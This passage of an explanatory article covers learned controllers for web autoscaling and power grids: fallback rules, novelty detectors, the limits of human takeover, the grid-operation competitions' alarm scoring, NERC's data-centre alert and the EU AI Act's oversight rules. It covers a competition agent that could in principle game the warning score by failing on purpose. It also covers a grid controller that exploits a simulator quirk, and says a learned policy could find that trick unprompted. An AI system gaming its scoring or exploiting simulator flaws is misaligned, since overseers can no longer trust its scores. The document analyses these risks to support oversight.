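A good forecast already includes regular peaks such as the evening rush, so comparing load with it avoids the daily alarms that a detector based on a moving average may raise. The 10% allowance matters because even a perfectly accurate range from the 10th to the 90th percentile leaves out one reading in five.

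BAScaler uses a PPO policy to correct the number of replicas in ordinary conditions but skips this correction during a burst, so it too takes control away from a learned policy. However, a false alarm mainly leaves some replicas idle for a short time.

In a simulation using ten records of Wikipedia page views, BAScaler exceeded its response-time limit in 1.6% of steps, compared with 8.1% for the Kubernetes rule, at about 2% higher cost. When Meng and colleagues removed the burst component, violations rose to about 1.7 times their previous level, but cost fell by only 1% because BAScaler had used the extra capacity only during bursts.

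The simulation probably favours BAScaler, because Meng and colleagues built it from the same kind of response-time model that BAScaler uses to choose replicas. In a test on real servers with two of the records, BAScaler had violations in 2.2% of steps, compared with 10.8% for the Kubernetes rule, at a similar cost. They did not repeat the test without the burst component on real servers, so this result can't show how much that component contributed.

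BAScaler also relies on learned models during a burst. The type of response-time model it uses tends towards a constant prediction far from its training data. If a burst goes far beyond any recorded load, the model may therefore recommend too few replicas, and the policy that normally corrects its errors is switched off during bursts.

### When the fallback rule is no better

A detector can show that conditions are unfamiliar to the policy, but not that the fallback rule would do better. The bursts in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, unlike its sudden spike, exceeded the highest training load by a fifth, so a novelty detector would probably have flagged them. Yet the rule had more than twice as many violations as PPO on those bursts, so switching to it would probably have made things worse. Value disagreement is partly meant to solve this problem, because it lets the policy keep control on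 unfamiliar inputs if its reward estimates still agree. Input novelty was still the safer choice in Rotman and colleagues' tests, where the rule was usually better on unfamiliar data.

Some fallback rules can't address the cause of the overload. Mao and colleagues state that theirs drains the queues only while load is below the servers' total capacity. If load is twice that capacity, the backlog grows however evenly the rule distributes the requests. Stopping duplicate requests likewise helps only when duplicates, rather than customers alone, have caused the overload.

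The rule also has to work with the measurements available during a spike. In Khilji and colleagues' test, a ten-second delay in the readings made a simple threshold rule add and remove replicas in wide swings. If late readings caused the policy's errors, such a rule may do no better. A fallback rule therefore needs to be tested under spikes, with the same faults and delays as the policy.

### Switching too late

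In the ten-replica example, suppose the fallback rule takes over when the backlog exceeds 50 requests per replica, or 500 in total. After the jump to 2,100 requests per second, the backlog passes that threshold in less than half a second, but the next decision may be 15 seconds away. The table assumes that the policy does nothing for the first four steps and that the rule adds replicas as fast as the scaling limit allows.

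| When the controller starts adding replicas | Peak backlog |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 103,500 |
| After 15 seconds, because of the queue limit | 120,000 |
| After 45 seconds, because of three novelty alarms in a row | 153,000 |
| After 60 seconds, without a safeguard | 169,500 |

A novelty detector that waits for confirmation can be slower than a queue limit in a sudden spike, but it is faster when load rises more gradually. At the pace of the student's photo page, load starts at 700 requests per second and grows by about 180 each minute. If the detector flags anything above 850, it raises its third alarm after 90 seconds, before load exceeds capacity. The queue limit would not trigger a switch until 120 seconds.

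A fallback rule also has to recover from the policy's mistakes. If the policy removed two replicas just before the jump, the rule starts with a further shortfall of 200 requests per second, and replacements take a minute to start. Mao and colleagues require a fallback rule to return the system to safety from whatever state it takes over, but no rule can do this immediately when new capacity takes time to arrive.

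This safeguard's guarantee also does not cover spikes. Mao and colleagues prove that declaring some states off limits does not change which policy is best, provided the best policy never enters those states. When load can triple without warning, every policy will sometimes have long queues unless it keeps a large reserve. Training would then penalise the policy for spikes it could not prevent, and might lead it to keep more spare capacity than its owner wants.

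### Changes missing from the measurements

A novelty detector can respond only to changes that affect its inputs. Rotman and colleagues' detector received only network speeds, so it could not have detected a change in the videos. An autoscaler's detector that receives only the total request rate would miss a data spike such as the advertising campaign, which barely changed the total volume. The detector also needs raw values, because clipped inputs would lack information about the size of a spike, as they do for the policy.

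Adding more measurements closes some of these gaps but increases false alarms. With 20 independent measurements, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector would raise at least one false alarm in about 18% of ordinary steps. To keep the overall rate at 1%, designers would have to lower the rate for each measurement to about 0.05%, which would make the detector less sensitive to changes in each one.

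A limit on the longest queue can detect a data spike without information about what customers request, because requests pile up at the machine that holds the popular data. But a fallback rule that only adds replicas may not shorten that queue.

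## When is a person still needed, and can that person act in time?

During a data spike, an engineer can look up what customers are requesting and copy the popular data to other machines. Such cases are the main reason to keep people involved in systems that normally run themselves. But in the ten-replica example the backlog peaks after 135 seconds, so an on-call engineer who has to log in and find the cause can't be the first response. People can still do a lot before a spike and after its first minutes. On a power grid, some problems build up over half an hour or more, so people may also be able to act during the buildup.

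### What a person can add

A person can use information that never reaches the controller. They may hear from the marketing department that a television advertisement will run at eight, or know that a sensor reads zero because somebody unplugged it. Learned controllers can tolerate some bad readings. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) disturbed the inputs of an agent running a small simulated grid, and in one setting the grid still survived about 95% as long as it did without the disturbance. But if a sensor is stuck at a plausible value, the policy may have nothing to compare it with, while an operator can call the substation to check the reading.

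People also have to decide who loses power when supply falls short. Minimising cost doesn't settle whether a factory or a residential district should lose it first. Engineers can program an order of priority once someone has chosen it.

The third argument is that a person can answer for the decision. Customers and courts can ask an operator for reasons and hold the company responsible. This argument is weaker if the operator had no real chance to intervene, because the operator then takes the blame for something a machine did in seconds.

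Some writers object to treating people mainly as a source of error. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) describes variability in human performance as an indispensable asset, without which few of the usual safety measures would work. An operator who departs from the manual may be making a mistake or may have noticed something its authors didn't foresee.

But people can be unprepared for rare events too. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) cites the Texas power cuts of early 2021 as a case where operators struggled with conditions they seldom met. Like a policy's training distribution, an operator's experience covers a limited range of conditions, and automation can narrow that range.

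### How automation makes the operator's job harder

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how designers of process plants and aircraft automate the tasks they know how to and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch for failures and take over when one occurs, which is harder than running the plant by hand.

Taking over requires practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched a screen for years may control the process like a beginner. An engineer out of practice at scaling a service by hand might add replicas, see no improvement during the minute they take to start, add more, and then remove too many.

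An operator also needs to know what the system is currently doing. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person called in by an alarm starts without that knowledge, usually when the process is behaving strangely.

In laboratory tests of vigilance, even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Constant monitoring therefore requires an automatic alarm, and somebody then has to notice if the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

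People check a controller less carefully the longer it works well. It may also process more measurements, and faster, than anyone can follow, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. A good controller can hide a developing fault. If a software error slowly reduces the number of requests each replica can handle, an autoscaler adds replicas to compensate, and delays stay normal until it reaches its replica limit. Bainbridge recommends that controllers also monitor for unusual changes of this kind, and that automatic systems fail obviously instead of gradually.

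If operators trust a controller too little, its work is wasted. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. She also describes a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. More recently, Marot and colleagues cite research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which advanced AI partners could be frustrating teammates for people playing a cooperative card game.

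Bainbridge suggests that operators either control the system by hand for a short period in each shift or practice on a simulator. A simulator has the same limit for operators as for a policy, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She therefore recommends teaching general strategies instead of specific responses. Her final irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

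Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and did not test these ideas in a single experiment. The half-hour limit comes from tasks in which almost nothing happened, and grid operators usually have more to do. She accepts that operators who deal with frequent alarms gain plenty of experience, so her argument is strongest for systems that almost never need a person to step in.

### A competition in warning the operator

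Since 2019, a series of competitions has tested how well programs, called agents, can run a simulated power grid. RTE, which operates the French transmission network, launched the series under the name Learning to Run a Power Network (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). Many of the agents contain learned policies.

Power spreads through the network according to physical laws, so no one can send it along a chosen line. If an overloaded line disconnects, its power moves to other lines and may overload them too. An agent can change the flows cheaply by switching lines on and off or by regrouping the connections inside a substation. It can also pay power stations to change their output, which costs more.

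The 2021 edition added a warning task. Each of the 24 test scenarios covered a week in five-minute steps. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day, for between two and eight hours. A line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected automatically. The scenario ended as soon as any customer lost supply, so the agents never had to decide which customers to cut off.

An agent that doubted it could cope was supposed to send an alarm that named one of three areas of the grid. To discourage constant alarms, Marot and colleagues modelled the operator's attention as a budget:

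after an alarm: budget = budget − 1

after a step without an alarm: budget = budget + 1.5 ÷ 288

An agent needed 192 steps, or 16 hours at 288 steps per day, to regain one alarm. Its alarm budget could not exceed 3, and it could not send an alarm when the budget was below 1.

An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout, and the ideal was 35 minutes. That is slightly longer than the time Bainbridge's operators took to get to know the state of their plant. Marot and colleagues give this formula for an alarm's score:

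score = 100 × (1 − |35 − minutes of warning| ÷ 25) × area factor

The area factor was 1 for the right area and 0.67 for a wrong one. A blackout without a valid alarm scored −200, and a scenario with no blackout scored 100. The warning score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

Under these rules, an agent earned as many warning points for a perfectly timed alarm before a blackout as for avoiding the blackout. It could in principle have sent an alarm and then failed on purpose, although the blackout would have hurt its cost score. Marot and colleagues looked for this in the scenarios that the two best agents failed and found no sign of it.

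### Nine valid alarms

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 scenarios. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight.

| Agent | Blackouts | Valid warnings | Alarms per day | Warning score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 8 | 5 | 0.63 | 51.9 | 57.5 |
| Runner-up | 8 | 4 | 0.78 | 31.2 | 47.6 |

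Surviving 16 scenarios by itself earned the winner an average of 67 warning points, so its eight blackouts lowered its warning score even though it predicted most of them.

Eight of the nine valid alarms appear to have named the wrong area. This inference comes from the published scores, which don't fit the formula above but fit exactly if the fraction is squared. With that change, an alarm 20 minutes ahead would earn 64 points for the right area and 42.7 for a wrong one, and both agents received 42.7 for such an alarm. Guessing among three areas would have been right about three times in nine. An operator who relied on these alarms would usually have started looking in the wrong place.

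In six of the seven blackouts without a valid alarm, the agent's best alarm came too late, only ten minutes before the blackout. In the seventh, it came 75 minutes before, and the agent then ran out of budget. According to Marot and colleagues, late alarms often followed an attack on a high-voltage line, after which the grid collapsed too soon for a useful warning.

The winner ran for about 132 simulated days at 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 83 alarms in total. Five of them, about one in 17, preceded a blackout by the right amount of time. Many of the others may not have been pure mistakes, because the agent could have been in real difficulty and then found a way out. An operator could handle one alarm every day and a half, far fewer than the 58 a day from the novelty detector in the earlier example.

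Marot and colleagues then tested simple alarm rules on two agents, one that did nothing and one that used simulation to search for good actions. The first rule raised an alarm when a line was out of service and another was overloaded. Each agent failed all 24 month-long scenarios. The rule gave a successful warning in 14 of them for the passive agent but only 10 for the active one. A second rule also simulated the loss of further lines, which raised the number of successful warnings to 21 and 13.

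The active agent's failures were harder to predict because it solved the easy problems itself. An overload usually led to collapse for the passive agent but was often harmless for the active one, and alarms for these harmless overloads used up the budget. The same difficulty could arise with any controller that improves, because the remaining failures are the ones that simple signs don't reveal.

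The competition used a formula in place of a human operator. The alarms did not change what happened on the grid, so the results can't show whether a real person with 35 minutes' notice would have prevented any of the blackouts.

### Later editions and research

The 2023 competition used a larger grid with 186 lines. Agents now had to raise an alert when they expected to be unable to handle the loss of a line within the next hour. The alert warns of a weakness, which need not lead to a blackout if the line stays in service.

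Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the company that won, gives these scores:

| Agent | Total | Operation | Use of renewable energy | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 |
| Second place | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 |
| Third place | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

Artelys won because its warnings were better. The second agent ran the grid slightly better and used much more of the available renewable energy. The total scores are consistent with weights of 60% for operation, 15% for renewable energy and 25% for warnings, so Artelys gained about 3 points on warnings and lost about 2.2 on the other two measures. The white paper comes from a vendor, and a score of 61 doesn't show how many warnings were right.

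Learning when to warn is difficult because the agent gets little feedback. According to the documentation of Grid2Op, the competitions' simulator, the reward for alerts arrives late and is zero in the vast majority of steps, because attacks and blackouts are infrequent. An autoscaler that learns from yearly spikes gets just as little feedback.

Other researchers have tried to predict failures with a separate model, which engineers can add to an existing agent without retraining the policy. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) examined the failures of three agents, found five groups with distinct causes, and compared five kinds of model for predicting failures.

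A 2026 edition of the competition produced a better survival record, but *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring rule that gave no points for warnings. The paper's controller completed 189 of 208 week-long test scenarios without a learned policy. It generates candidate actions using standard approximations of power flow, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and chooses the best. It decided in less than 0.77 seconds in 99% of cases.

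Krame Kadurha and colleagues also tried adding learned parts. A network that proposed further actions brought no detectable benefit, one that ranked the actions only matched the hand-written formula, and a policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. Models meant to predict which actions would let the grid survive a further disturbance, between about 3 and 17 hours later, ranked the options only slightly better than chance (0.57 to 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing). The researchers limit these conclusions to the models they tested. Ranking actions is a different task from warning an operator, but early warnings would also be difficult if models predict poorly several hours ahead.

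Part of the controller's success depended on a quirk of the simulator. The opponent cancelled an attack if any line on its target list for that region was already out of service. The controller therefore kept one such line disconnected in each of the three regions whenever the grid wasn't heavily loaded. In 764 local test runs, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of completed runs from 679 to 706. Krame Kadurha and colleagues designed the controller to do this, and they explain that a different attacker could exploit the missing lines. A learned policy could find the same trick unprompted, and nobody could tell from its score alone. A person would have to examine its actions and recognise that a storm can still damage the grid when a line is already out of service.

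*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision tools in a grid control room. It offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines and leaves them in full control. The paper describes the use of such tools in control rooms as still at an early stage.

### Data centres that disconnect within seconds

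New kinds of demand can leave operators without the experience or time to respond. On 4 May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's main power grids, issued a Level 3 alert about data centres and other large computing loads. NERC had issued alerts at this level only twice before in 58 years, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026).

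Sudden falls in demand are dangerous, as is growth. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that large customers' consumption has dropped and oscillated strongly within seconds, which leaves "little or no room for real-time responses". When a large load disappears, power stations produce too much, and generation has to fall just as quickly. A controller trained only on upward spikes would not have been trained to handle this.

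NERC (2026) states in a background document for the alert that current planning studies did not predict these losses of load. The alert itself, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), adds that the companies NERC had questioned generally lacked sufficient processes and procedures for the risks.

As the alert's title suggests, much of the remedy is work that people do beforehand, such as building better models, installing instruments and setting automatic protection. Better models would also turn some unseen events into rare ones that engineers can simulate. NERC's update describes seven actions that companies "must implement". *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the actions are not mandatory standards and that companies face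 no penalty for not taking them. Companies did have to answer 33 questions about the actions by 3 August.

### How much time each form of oversight needs

Bainbridge argues that the right response depends on how quickly a process can fail. If the process can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down by hand. If it can fail within a few seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, and if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. When failure takes longer than a few seconds but still leaves too little time for diagnosis, operators may be able to gain time with actions they have practised until they can do them without thinking.

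| Form of oversight | Time the person has | Example: web service | Example: power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Days or longer | Minimum and maximum number of replicas | Settings for automatic protection |
| Capacity raised before a known event | Hours or days | Extra replicas before a sale | Preparation for planned maintenance |
| Approval of single actions | Seconds for a web service, minutes for a grid | Confirming each change in replicas | Choosing one of several plans |
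| Takeover after an alarm | Minutes | Clearing a queue that has already formed | Studying the problem before lines fail |
| Review afterwards | Days or longer | Adding the spike to the simulator | Looking for actions that exploit the simulator |

Limits set in advance work however fast the load rises, because a person sets them before the event starts. They can also do harm. If an owner caps the ten-replica service at 15 replicas to control the bill, the jump to 2,100 requests per second exceeds capacity by 600 requests per second, and the backlog grows until the load falls or somebody raises the cap.

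Preparing for a known event is the best use of information the controller lacks, and the 2026 grid controller provides some evidence that it works. It receives a schedule of planned line outages and tests each one in simulation up to an hour ahead. If the grid would not cope, it rearranges the connections before the outage. Without this step, completed runs fell from 706 to 689 out of 764, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. This controller already had the schedule as an input, but a person has to supply it when the controller doesn't.

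Having a person approve each action is practical for systems that act infrequently. The winner of the 2021 competition acted about 24 times a week, so an operator could have checked every action. An autoscaler makes 5,760 decisions a day. Even if only adding replicas needed approval, the delay would increase the backlog. In the ten-replica example, if an engineer already at the screen took 30 seconds to approve each pair of replicas before the controller requested the next, the backlog would peak at 174,000 requests instead of 103,500. Faster approval would reduce the backlog, but an engineer who approves every addition immediately has no time to check it.

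An engineer who takes over after an alarm can help more than the 135-second peak suggests. Suppose the automatic controller stops at 22 replicas, as in the original example, and an engineer reaches the screen five minutes after the jump. The queue still holds 87,000 requests and would take another 14 and a half minutes to clear. If the engineer immediately orders ten more replicas, they start a minute later and the queue clears 74 seconds after that. Normal service returns about 12 minutes sooner, although a controller with a better rule for clearing queues could do the same without help.

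On a grid, the time an operator has to act depends on the fault. In the 2026 simulator, a line can stay moderately overloaded for 15 minutes, but it disconnects at once if it carries more than twice its limit. An operator may be able to relieve a moderate overload with a practised action, but only automatic protection can respond to a severe one.

Reviewing an event afterward is too late to change its outcome but can prevent the next failure. Reviewers can check whether the controller or the spike caused the damage, add the event to the simulator, and correct a penalty or limit that led to a bad decision. They should also review successful days, because a policy that exploits an error in its simulator may score very well.

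### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be made aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article doesn't require a person to approve each action. The oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

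The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An ordinary shop's autoscaler or stock controller is unlikely to qualify, but a controller that protects a power grid from dangerous overloads is much more likely to. A controller that runs the grid day to day is harder to classify, because the Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function.

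These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports the new dates.

Article 14 also specifies that a stop function should bring the system to a halt in a safe state. For a controller that matches supply to demand, a safe stop would have to start a fallback rule the moment the policy is switched off. Otherwise, if an engineer stopped the autoscaler just after load tripled, ten replicas would be left to serve 2,100 requests per second.
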